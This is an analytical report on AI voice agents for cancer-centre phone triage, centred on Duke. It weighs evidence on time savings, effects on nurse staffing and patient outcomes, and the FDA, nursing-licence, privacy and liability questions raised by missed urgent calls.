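At a New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). That gave staff more to review. Replies to patients still went out 6.76% sooner, although staff took slightly more steps.

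Most of these studies used GPT-4, and newer models probably write better drafts. But Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, still warns that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply themselves. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. Their paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), uses a language model to compare each draft with an expert's reply and count what a clinician would keep, delete and add. For example, if a clinician keeps four sentences of a ten-sentence draft and the finished reply needs six, the clinician has six sentences to delete and two to write. The researchers have not yet measured how long this editing takes.

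In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require her to adjust her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Omitting a question like that is a bigger problem on a triage line than omitting a sentence, because the nurse has to call the patient back to ask it.

Software that sorts messages has done better, and sorting is closer to what Duke's agent does. Anderson and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 messages to label new ones as urgent, clinician, refill, schedule or form. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the model's results at four outpatient sites were compared with unsorted messages from the same two weeks. The median time before staff first opened, forwarded or answered a message was an hour shorter with sorting, and the median time to finish a conversation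 was 22.5 hours shorter. The median number of times staff handled each conversation fell by two.

Sorting messages probably saves time because they no longer go through people who would only forward them. Duke's agent could save time the same way by sending appointment requests directly to a scheduler. The agent also writes up the intake for a nurse, but this resembles drafting and is less likely to save much time.

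### What other cancer centres report

Highlands Oncology, a mid-sized US practice, already answers some calls with Kathy, a voice agent built by the company Canopy (Caffrey, 2026, in *AI in Oncology Practice*). Kathy checks who is calling, asks why they are calling and writes a ticket for staff. When a caller in a live demonstration mentioned vomiting, Kathy immediately transferred the call to a nurse. On a recent busy Monday, Kathy took nearly 20% of incoming calls, which Canopy compared to the work of almost three full-time employees.

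Highlands did not necessarily save three people's time, because the practice turns Kathy on at peak moments, such as Monday mornings and lunch hours, for calls that would otherwise go to voicemail or end with the caller hanging up. Patients gain because someone now learns what they wanted, but staff may end up with more tickets. Lucio Gordan, president of Florida Cancer Specialists, introduced Canopy's presentation and argued that such change was no longer optional. Caffrey gives no results from his own practice's phones.

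Patients at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto similarly had to leave a voicemail and wait when they needed their care team. Lovas, Krzyzanowska and colleagues tested a digital channel that collects structured details from patients and routes their requests (*Addressing challenges in telephone triage for outpatient oncology care*). It overtook voicemail after four months and carried 63% of requests over the last four months of the nine-month pilot.

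Leading triage staff told the researchers that the complete, structured requests made their work more efficient, but the abstract gives no timings. It also doesn't report whether the total number of requests rose, which could happen if typing a request is easier than leaving a voicemail. Only 21% of surveyed patients responded, of whom 74.4% were satisfied and 18.9% dissatisfied.

At Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, patients can text Remi, Reimagine Care's AI assistant. Reimagine Care (2026) announced that its service resolved 97% of encounters "without escalation to Moffitt providers", but the company's own nurses handled some of them. In Targeted Oncology's *Expanding Symptom Management Beyond the Clinic With AI-Assisted Virtual Care* (2026), Moffitt's chief quality officer, Timothy Hembree, explains that Remi asks about a symptom and grades its severity. If the grade is moderate or severe,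 Remi immediately passes the patient to a nurse or advanced practice provider at the company's virtual centre. Much of the work therefore moved from Moffitt's clinicians to Reimagine Care's.

The 97% also covers nearly 7,000 interactions that include routine check-ins, many of which presumably left nothing to resolve. Reimagine Care's other figures limit how much this could inflate the result. Emergency department referrals made up 2.4% of interactions, or about 168. If they all came from symptom encounters, and 6% of symptom encounters required the patient to leave home, there were at least 2,800 symptom encounters. Moffitt's own clinicians received about 210 escalations, so they dealt with at most 7.5% of symptom encounters, which is still a low share.

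Moffitt also hoped to reduce the messages its clinicians receive, which Hembree says have grown from about 40,000 a year to around 500,000. Even if each of the 7,000 interactions had replaced a message, the total would have fallen by only 1.4%. Moffitt deliberately kept the pilot small, and Hembree expects the relief for clinicians to become clearer as the programme grows. The published results have no comparison group.

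### Who gets the time

Diverting a third of calls removes less than a third of the work if the diverted calls are shorter than average. Suppose four nurses answer 21 calls an hour, averaging ten minutes each. An agent then takes over seven calls that average six minutes, and none of them comes back to a nurse. The remaining 14 calls average 12 minutes, so the nurses' work falls by only a fifth, from 210 minutes to 168.

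The table shows how long callers would wait on average. It uses the standard formula for phone queues, Erlang C, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up.

| Situation | Nurses | Share of nurses' time on calls | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 4 | 88% | 15 minutes |
| With the agent | 4 | 70% | 4 minutes |
| With the agent and one post fewer | 3 | 93% | 53 minutes |

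A feverish caller gets through much sooner if all four nurses stay, even if nobody plans how to use the free time. If the hospital cuts one post, the wait more than triples, though in practice a queue that long would take hours to build up and many callers would give up first. But a manager who saw calls fall by a third might well think that three nurses were enough.

Hospitals can also use the saved time to see more patients, as a *JAMA* study of AI scribes suggests. The scribes, which write up a clinician's notes from a recording of the visit, saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to Particle.news' *JAMA Study Finds AI Scribes Save Minutes, Not Evenings*. The researchers linked the savings to about one extra visit every two weeks, but found no significant drop in charting after hours. If Duke used the agent to take on more patients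 with the same nurses, more people would get treatment, but callers might wait as long as before.

Faster intake also helps little if no clinician is free to take over. Reimagine Care's chief executive, Dan Nardi, illustrated his service with the example of a woman who notices redness around her incision four days into chemotherapy. In Caffrey's account, she texts Remi at 8.35 pm, and the software triages her in six minutes. A nurse takes over at 8.41, an advanced practice nurse has seen her by video by 8.50, and a pharmacy has her antibiotic prescription by 9. The steps after triage took up most of those 25 minutes and depended on two nurses being available on a Thursday evening.

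### Whether patients do better

The best evidence that nurses' attention helps comes from trials of patient-reported outcomes, in which patients record their own symptoms and wellbeing, usually in regular questionnaires. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (2025) describes PRO-TECT, a trial of 1,191 patients with metastatic cancer at 52 US oncology practices. Researchers randomly assigned each practice to weekly symptom surveys or usual care. The care team got an alert if a survey showed a severe or worsening symptom.

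Patients at the survey practices made an average of 1.02 emergency visits in a year, compared with 1.30 under usual care. Their physical function deteriorated after a median of 12.6 months, compared with 8.5. They didn't live longer, although an earlier randomised trial by Ethan Basch, which Caffrey cites, had found a median survival of 31.2 months with self-reporting and 26.0 without. The benefit to daily life therefore looks well supported, but it is doubtful that self-reporting extends survival.

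Emergency visits fell by about 22% in PRO-TECT, while Reimagine Care advertises reductions of 70% in one presentation and 77% in an actuarial analysis of Medicare patients. The company's service does more than send surveys, and its nurses usually respond within minutes, so it may well have a larger effect. But patients who sign up for such a service and keep using it may differ from those who don't, and PRO-TECT used random assignment, which guards against that problem.

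The surveys need staff to follow up on the responses. *A Mixed-Method Case Study to Evaluate Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which sending symptom reports to busy clinicians, without extra support, did little for patients. The Mayo trial that Cheville discussed, *Electronic health record-facilitated symptom surveillance and collaborative care intervention in oncology (E2C2)* (2025), tested the effect of adding that support. It enrolled 50,207 patients in 15 groups of clinics. Every clinic used automated symptom surveys from the start, and the groups added remote care management in random order, at eight-month intervals. Care managers then used the electronic record to help them follow up on patients' symptoms.

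The overall difference was statistically significant but very small. On scales from 0 to 10, anxiety was 0.12 points lower with care management and depression was 0.08 points lower. The difference in pain, a leading reason for calls to cancer centres, was 0.04 points and could have been due to chance. These averages include many patients without serious symptoms, but the differences were about as small after a patient had reported a score of 4 or more.

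E2C2 used roughly as much staff time as Duke hopes to save. Its two or three full-time care managers and a fifth of a doctor's time add up to about 4,600 to 6,700 hours a year, compared with the 7,200 Duke projects it will save. Those hours would probably make little difference if they were spread across all patients. Duke could get more from them by concentrating on fewer patients, or on those already calling about a symptom.

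The E2C2 trial can't show whether a voice agent works. Some patients answered its surveys through an automated phone system, according to *Advancing Care Team Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems*, but the questions were fixed and the health system chose when to ask them. The software didn't have to interpret problems that patients were calling about. Patients in both arms also got the surveys, so comparing the arms measured the effect of the care managers, not the automation.

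A trial at Penn Medicine let a questionnaire replace the visit that immunotherapy patients normally have before every infusion to check for dangerous side effects. Raeke (2025) reports in *Text message tool addresses 'time toxicity' for cancer patients* that researchers randomly assigned patients to this visit or to 16 questions by text message. Patients in the text-message group who had normal blood tests and no symptoms could go straight to their infusion. The 16 patients who did so saved more than an hour per visit compared with 15 who had the usual visit.

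Another 19 patients, more than half of those who qualified for the fast track, saw their team anyway, because they or their clinicians preferred it or because of problems with coordination. Leaving them out of the comparison also weakens the randomisation, since the 16 who skipped the visit may have been healthier or easier to schedule. The researchers found no difference in hospital visits after the infusion, but 16 patients are too few to rule out a serious increase. The time saved was the patients', and the announcement has no figure for clinicians' time. The software also didn't have to spot symptoms in conversation. It asked about each one in writing, and a blood test provided a second check.

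Duke has a programme that could supply better outcome data. Duke AI Health's *PCORI HSII* describes a plan to introduce electronic symptom surveys at 47 sites in North Carolina for 7,050 adults with metastatic cancer. Duke will track symptoms and physical function, whether staff follow up on alerts, and how many patients visit an emergency department or are admitted to hospital. If Duke introduces the agent at different times in different locations, researchers could compare patients' results before and after its introduction at each one. They would have to separate the agent's effect from the surveys' effect, since the surveys may also reduce emergency visits and calls. The data would also leave out patients with early-stage cancer, many of whom have chemotherapy and can develop the same infections.

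The programme is also an obvious use for the saved time. Suppose 2,000 patients were completing weekly surveys at any one time, and one survey in ten raised an alert that took a nurse ten minutes. Handling the alerts would take about 1,730 hours a year, roughly a quarter of the projected saving. If all 7,050 patients benefited as much as those in PRO-TECT, they would make nearly 2,000 fewer emergency visits in a year. No comparable estimate exists for the effect of giving nurses more time between calls.

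### What happens to nursing posts

Yesil's article contains no commitment from Duke to keep or cut nursing posts. A hospital can cut posts without dismissing anyone by not replacing nurses who leave. Henry Ford Health's *Nurses Stay — and Thrive — Amid National Workforce Challenges* (2026) cites a national survey that put nurse turnover at 17.6% in 2025. At that rate, a hypothetical team of 20 triage nurses would lose about 3.5 nurses a year, roughly the number of full-time posts that 7,200 hours represent. If Duke left those jobs unfilled, it could turn the whole saving into lower costs within a year. At Henry Ford's own turnover rate of 9.8%, this would take nearly two years. The size of Duke's triage team isn't public, and the national rate covers hospital nurses generally, so turnover in oncology may differ.

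Vacancies also make a better outcome for nurses possible. If a triage line is already short of nurses, the agent may do work that nobody was doing, and the remaining nurses would notice only a shorter queue. However, Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control (2026) reports that US hospitals increased their nursing staff by 2.9% in 2025, down from 5.6% the year before, and cites an estimated national shortage of more than 250,000 registered nurses by 2028. A hospital that expects to struggle to recruit has good reason to keep its triage nurses, though it may want them on its wards.

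The Center for Cancer and Blood Disorders in Fort Worth handed all its triage to Reimagine Care's central team several years ago. Its chief executive, Barry Russo, said the practice had struggled to keep a consistent triage team. He told a conference in 2026 that the change had gone "way better than I thought it would". Caffrey doesn't report what happened to the practice's own triage nurses.

Suppliers tend to promise that their software won't replace anyone. Reimagine Care presents its service as a way for practices to work with their current employees. But David Oubre, an oncologist in Louisiana who uses AI for his notes, said at the Community Oncology Alliance's 2026 conference that AI would "probably replace a few jobs", though not those of physicians. On a line like Duke's, operators' and schedulers' jobs may be more at risk than nurses', because the agent's conversation with a caller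 who wants to move an appointment is much closer to their work than to a nurse's.

### A day of harder calls

If an agent takes the easy calls, hard calls make up a larger share of each nurse's work, but their number may not rise. In the hypothetical example of four nurses, each took about five calls an hour before the agent, including three or four longer, harder ones. With the agent, each nurse takes the same three or four hard calls and has more time between them. If one of the four posts is cut, each remaining nurse takes a third more hard calls, with no easy ones in between.

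Those short calls may have given nurses a rest. A nurse who has just sent a frightened patient to hospital might welcome spending two minutes moving an appointment. Russo thought triage was hard to staff because it meant "listening to patients have problems all day long." Oncology Nursing News' *Fox Chase Study* (2026) reports that many new nurses leave the bedside because of emotional strain and too little support from their institutions. Bedside work differs from phone work, but an agent does nothing about either problem unless managers use the time it frees to support nurses.

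A heavy workload also strains nurses. Most oncology nurses in a 2025 US survey said their workload had grown since the pandemic, according to CancerNetwork. Oncology Nursing News (2026) cites another survey in which 29% of cancer centre leaders named high patient volume as the main cause of burnout and 19% named inadequate staffing. LeanTaaS, which ran that survey, sells scheduling software to cancer centres, and leaders may see the problem differently from nurses. If volume is the main cause, an agent that shortens the queue could help even though the remaining calls are harder.

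Studies of AI-drafted replies suggest that software can make work feel easier even when it doesn't save time. In a Stanford pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, clinicians spent as long on messages as before, but their scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved. The researchers suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports that time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened.

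Nurses may gain more than doctors. *Why nurses like AI for MyChart messages*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nurses at UCHealth in Colorado rated the drafts more favourably than physicians did, and were the most likely to say the tool helped them stay within their scope of practice and forward fewer messages. The evidence is weak, because the study included only 12 nurses, according to Hu and colleagues. A good intake summary might help a triage nurse in a similar way, because she could start with the patient's symptoms instead of asking for a date of birth and a list of medicines.

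The comparison is limited because a triage nurse with a patient waiting on the line can't put off a difficult call the way a clinician can put off a difficult message. Duke could learn early whether the new mix of calls wears nurses down by asking them at each location before it introduces the agent and again a few months later. If the new mix does wear them down, nurses could spend part of each shift on symptom alerts or in the clinic, which would use some of the hours the agent saves.

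## Who answers for the agent's mistakes

Suppose the agent moves Thursday's appointment for the woman with chills, nobody rings her back, and on Saturday an ambulance takes her to hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Duke would probably be the main target of a lawsuit, because it chose to put the agent between her and the nurses. The rules Duke and Ellipsis had to follow beforehand depend on the agent's task. Few apply if it takes messages, and several more apply if it ranks callers by urgency. Advising callers raises different questions.

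### When the agent counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including, according to FDA slides, software for administrative support of a health care facility. An agent that takes a caller's name and reschedules an appointment fits this exemption.

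Another exemption covers software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains its four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, which includes symptoms.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
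4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

An agent that ranks callers by urgency will have difficulty meeting the fourth condition. FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's output. People also rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Software that sorts patients with back pain into a care pathway can therefore escape enforcement if the pain is chronic, but not if it follows an injury. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, officials explained that time pressure no longer counts under the third condition. That makes little difference to a triage line, which still has to meet the fourth.

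FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. An agent that flags chills after chemotherapy comes close to this. Duke could argue that the agent only routes calls, as a receptionist does, and leaves the nurse to work out what is wrong. This argument is stronger if the agent transfers everyone who mentions a fever than if it calculates each caller's risk of infection. It is weakest for calls the agent holds back, because no nurse then has a recommendation to check.

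FDA classes software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, but it chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of these products, including symptom questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility. An agent that asks a caller fixed questions and suggests urgent care might therefore face less scrutiny than one that warns a nurse about sepsis.

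The table applies FDA's examples to the woman's call. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since FDA hasn't published a ruling on Duke's agent.

| What the agent does | Closest FDA example | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her appointment | administrative support | not a device |
| Summarises her answers for a nurse | patient data reports and summaries | not a device if it meets all four conditions |
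| Flags a possible infection as urgent | sepsis alert | probably a device |
| Asks set questions and suggests where to go | symptom questionnaire | device, but FDA probably wouldn't enforce the rules |
| Diagnoses an illness from her voice | cough analysis to diagnose bronchitis | device |

The questionnaire exemption may not cover a language model that generates its own questions. The exemption comes from FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which FDA issued two months before ChatGPT came out. It is also unclear whether FDA would regulate Sage's analysis of vocal cues. Using a caller's tone to choose a gentler reply is hardly a diagnosis, but using it to detect worsening mental health looks much more like one.

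FDA judges software largely by what its maker intends it to do, and marketing is evidence of that intent. Ellipsis Health advertises that Sage can now handle "real-time symptom assessment", and Clearstep's chief executive says patients get "clinical guidance" from it. Those claims make it harder to describe the combined product as an answering service, though Duke's version may do less than they describe. If FDA actively regulates the combined product as a device, most of the duties fall on Ellipsis as the manufacturer, including reporting serious injuries.

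FDA is reconsidering how to handle generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper that rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent that closes a cancer patient's call without involving a nurse would rate high on both. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA's paper leaves open which of these products are devices. FDA does make clear that a manufacturer must evaluate its finished device, even if another company supplies the language model, and it asks how manufacturers should detect changes to that model.

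Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights the paper's suggestion that software for patients may need stricter controls because patients are less able to spot its mistakes. That would reverse the present leniency, but it won't happen soon. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page stresses that the paper changes no policy. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA hopes to draft guidance over the coming year, though the draft would not be final policy.

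### What only a nurse may do

States, not FDA, license doctors and nurses. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

The North Carolina Board of Nursing treats nursing by phone as nursing, so a nurse who triages a patient in the state needs a North Carolina licence or a multistate one. The board's rules let nurses delegate a task to an unlicensed person if it recurs often, follows set steps, varies little between patients and has a predictable outcome. The task also mustn't involve ongoing assessment or decisions that can't be separated from the task itself.

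Taking a message and reading out a fixed list of questions both pass this test easily. Deciding that a caller's chills can wait fails it, because that is an assessment. It would be odd if Duke could let software make a decision that it couldn't let an unlicensed operator make.

However, the delegation rules are about people. The board can discipline a nurse but not a voice agent, and it isn't clear that a nurse "delegates" anything when the hospital installs software that answers the phone first. The board's authority would matter most for nurses who write the agent's questions, supervise its queue or act on its summaries. A nurse who accepted a "routine" label without reading the symptoms could have to explain that to the board.

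### Recordings, disclosure and discrimination

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects a recording that identifies a patient and concerns her care, whether she called about chills or an appointment. Duke can use the recording for treatment without asking her permission. Ellipsis can handle the recording only under a contract that limits what the company does with the data, and it needs similar contracts with any subcontractor that receives identifiable calls, such as a company that hosts the language model.

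Whether Ellipsis may train software on Duke's calls depends partly on that contract, which isn't public. HIPAA no longer applies once a company has properly removed everything that identifies the patient, but the standard list of identifiers includes voice prints, so deleting the woman's name from a recording isn't enough. A transcript is easier to anonymize, though it loses the vocal cues Ellipsis would want.

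North Carolina allows a phone call to be recorded if one party consents, so Duke probably doesn't need the caller's agreement. The state doesn't seem to have a law requiring hospitals to tell callers they are speaking to an AI, though Duke may well tell them anyway.

Since January 2025, California has required hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health to say so and explain how to reach a person. On a phone call, the notice must come at the beginning and again at the end. Appointments and billing are exempt, as are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The exemption for appointments is hard to use on a triage line because a call about scheduling can become clinical. The woman with chills starts by rescheduling, but her call becomes clinical in the second sentence, when it is too late to give the notice at the beginning.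 A Californian cancer centre would be wise to give the notice on every call.

Whether a 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule applies also depends on the agent's task. The rule covers any tool that hospitals receiving federal money use to support clinical decisions. When the US health department adopted the rule, it gave patient scheduling as an example of a use that isn't covered. The rule therefore probably exempts an agent that only books appointments, but not one that ranks symptoms.

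Under this rule, a hospital must not discriminate through such a tool by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That second duty might not cover a voice agent, which could misunderstand callers with a particular accent more often, or cut off people who speak slowly after throat surgery, without using national origin or disability as an input. The general ban would still apply, so Duke should compare how often the agent misses urgent callers in different groups.

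### How Duke reviews its AI tools

Duke's review process is more developed than these rules require. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos runs its AI evaluation and governance programme. Duke University says the reviews cover technical performance, safety, fairness, usability, transparency and legal compliance. Clinicians test whether they can understand a tool's output and whether it helps them in their work.

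Michael Cary, a professor in Duke's nursing school, studies whether such tools work equally well for different patients. He cites algorithms that used past health spending to measure how ill people were. Patients with poor access to care had spent less, so the software underestimated their needs. Duke's agent could repeat the mistake if Duke tuned it on past calls that operators had marked urgent, because it would learn to miss the same kinds of urgent callers that the operators missed.

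Economou-Zavlanos and her colleagues published a framework in 2022 for overseeing the hospital's prediction models. A model first runs silently, so that staff can check its output before it affects anyone. Duke then tests whether the model helps before deploying it generally, and continues to review it afterwards.

It isn't known whether Duke's agent went through those stages. The framework was designed for clinical decision support, so an agent that Duke classed as administrative might have had a lighter review. Duke doesn't appear to have published any review of it, and the agent isn't among the projects in the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's 2026 report.

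The institute does publish test results for tools it builds itself. Two critical care doctors checked the facts in 8,924 outputs from software that summarises patients for the next shift in a heart and lung intensive care unit, and 98.4% passed. An equivalent figure for the triage line would be the share of intake summaries that correctly recorded every symptom a caller mentioned.

The institute belongs to the Health AI Partnership, a network that has a framework for what vendors should disclose about performance, safety and governance. The institute also has a "Solution Facts Label" for generative AI, which is meant to give patients, staff, administrators and regulators different levels of detail. A completed label for Sage would resolve many of the questions about its review, including who at Duke can switch it off.

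The abandoned trial of a voice agent for lung cancer patients had a different kind of oversight. Duke Health's page lists a research ethics board number for the trial, and Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry classes the agent as a "device", a registry category, not an FDA decision. Hospitals often treat changes to their own services as quality improvement, which usually needs neither ethics approval nor patients' consent. If Duke ran the phone pilot that way, callers had fewer formal protections than the trial's volunteers would have had.

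### If an urgent call is missed

No court appears to have decided a case about an AI voice agent that missed an urgent medical call. The nearest precedent, *Shannon v. McNulty* (1998), involves nurses. A pregnant woman in Pennsylvania called her health insurer's triage line with symptoms of premature labour, and her baby was born very early and died. An appeals court let her sue the insurer for its nurses' mistakes and for failing to run the line with reasonable care.

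The second ground would matter more for the woman with chills. An agent isn't an employee, so her lawyers would probably argue that Duke was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring it. Pennsylvania's decision doesn't bind North Carolina's courts, but the argument doesn't depend on who or what answers the phone. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

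An audit could help either side. If Duke regularly checked for urgent callers the agent had missed and fixed the problems it found, that would be good evidence of reasonable care. If Duke found that the agent missed one urgent caller in ten and changed nothing, the audit records could be very damaging to Duke, provided the woman's lawyers could get them.

A nurse who never saw the call would be hard to blame. She would be easier to blame if a summary listing "chills" had been on her screen all Thursday. In *Connette v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Hospital Authority* (2022), North Carolina's Supreme Court dropped a 90-year-old rule that had largely protected nurses from liability for treatment decisions made under a doctor's supervision. A nurse or doctor who approved an unsafe list of questions for the agent might also face a claim, though suing the hospital would usually be simpler.

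The woman could sue Ellipsis too. North Carolina doesn't allow strict liability for defective products, so she would have to prove negligence or breach of warranty, perhaps by showing that the company knew its software often misheard "chills". Ellipsis might argue that software isn't a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward, but that was an early ruling that didn't decide the case.

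Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the most rigorous form of FDA approval protects a manufacturer from many state-law claims. A product that FDA has never reviewed gets no such protection, so staying outside device regulation saves Ellipsis work now but could leave it liable for more claims later. The contract between Duke and Ellipsis may also settle which of them pays.

The woman could lose her case even if the mistake was clear. In *Parkes v. Hermann* (2020), a doctor had missed a stroke, and prompt treatment would have given the patient about a 40% chance of a better result. North Carolina's Supreme Court refused to compensate the patient for losing that chance because she couldn't show that treatment would probably have helped.

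Infections are usually more treatable, but short delays cause a similar difficulty. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients die with prompt antibiotics and 15 in 100 die after a delay of a few hours. Ten of those 15 would have died anyway, so the hospital could argue that the delay probably didn't cause any particular death. If a two-day delay raised deaths to 40 in 100, it would have caused 30 of them, and a family would have a much stronger case. An agent that delays care by a few hours for many urgent callers could therefore do considerable harm without the hospital losing a lawsuit.

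North Carolina is also one of the few states where a patient whose own carelessness contributed to an injury can lose the whole claim. Duke might use that defence if the agent had clearly told the woman to go to hospital and she stayed at home. The defence would be much harder to use if she had mentioned her chills and the agent had offered her an appointment on Tuesday at ten.
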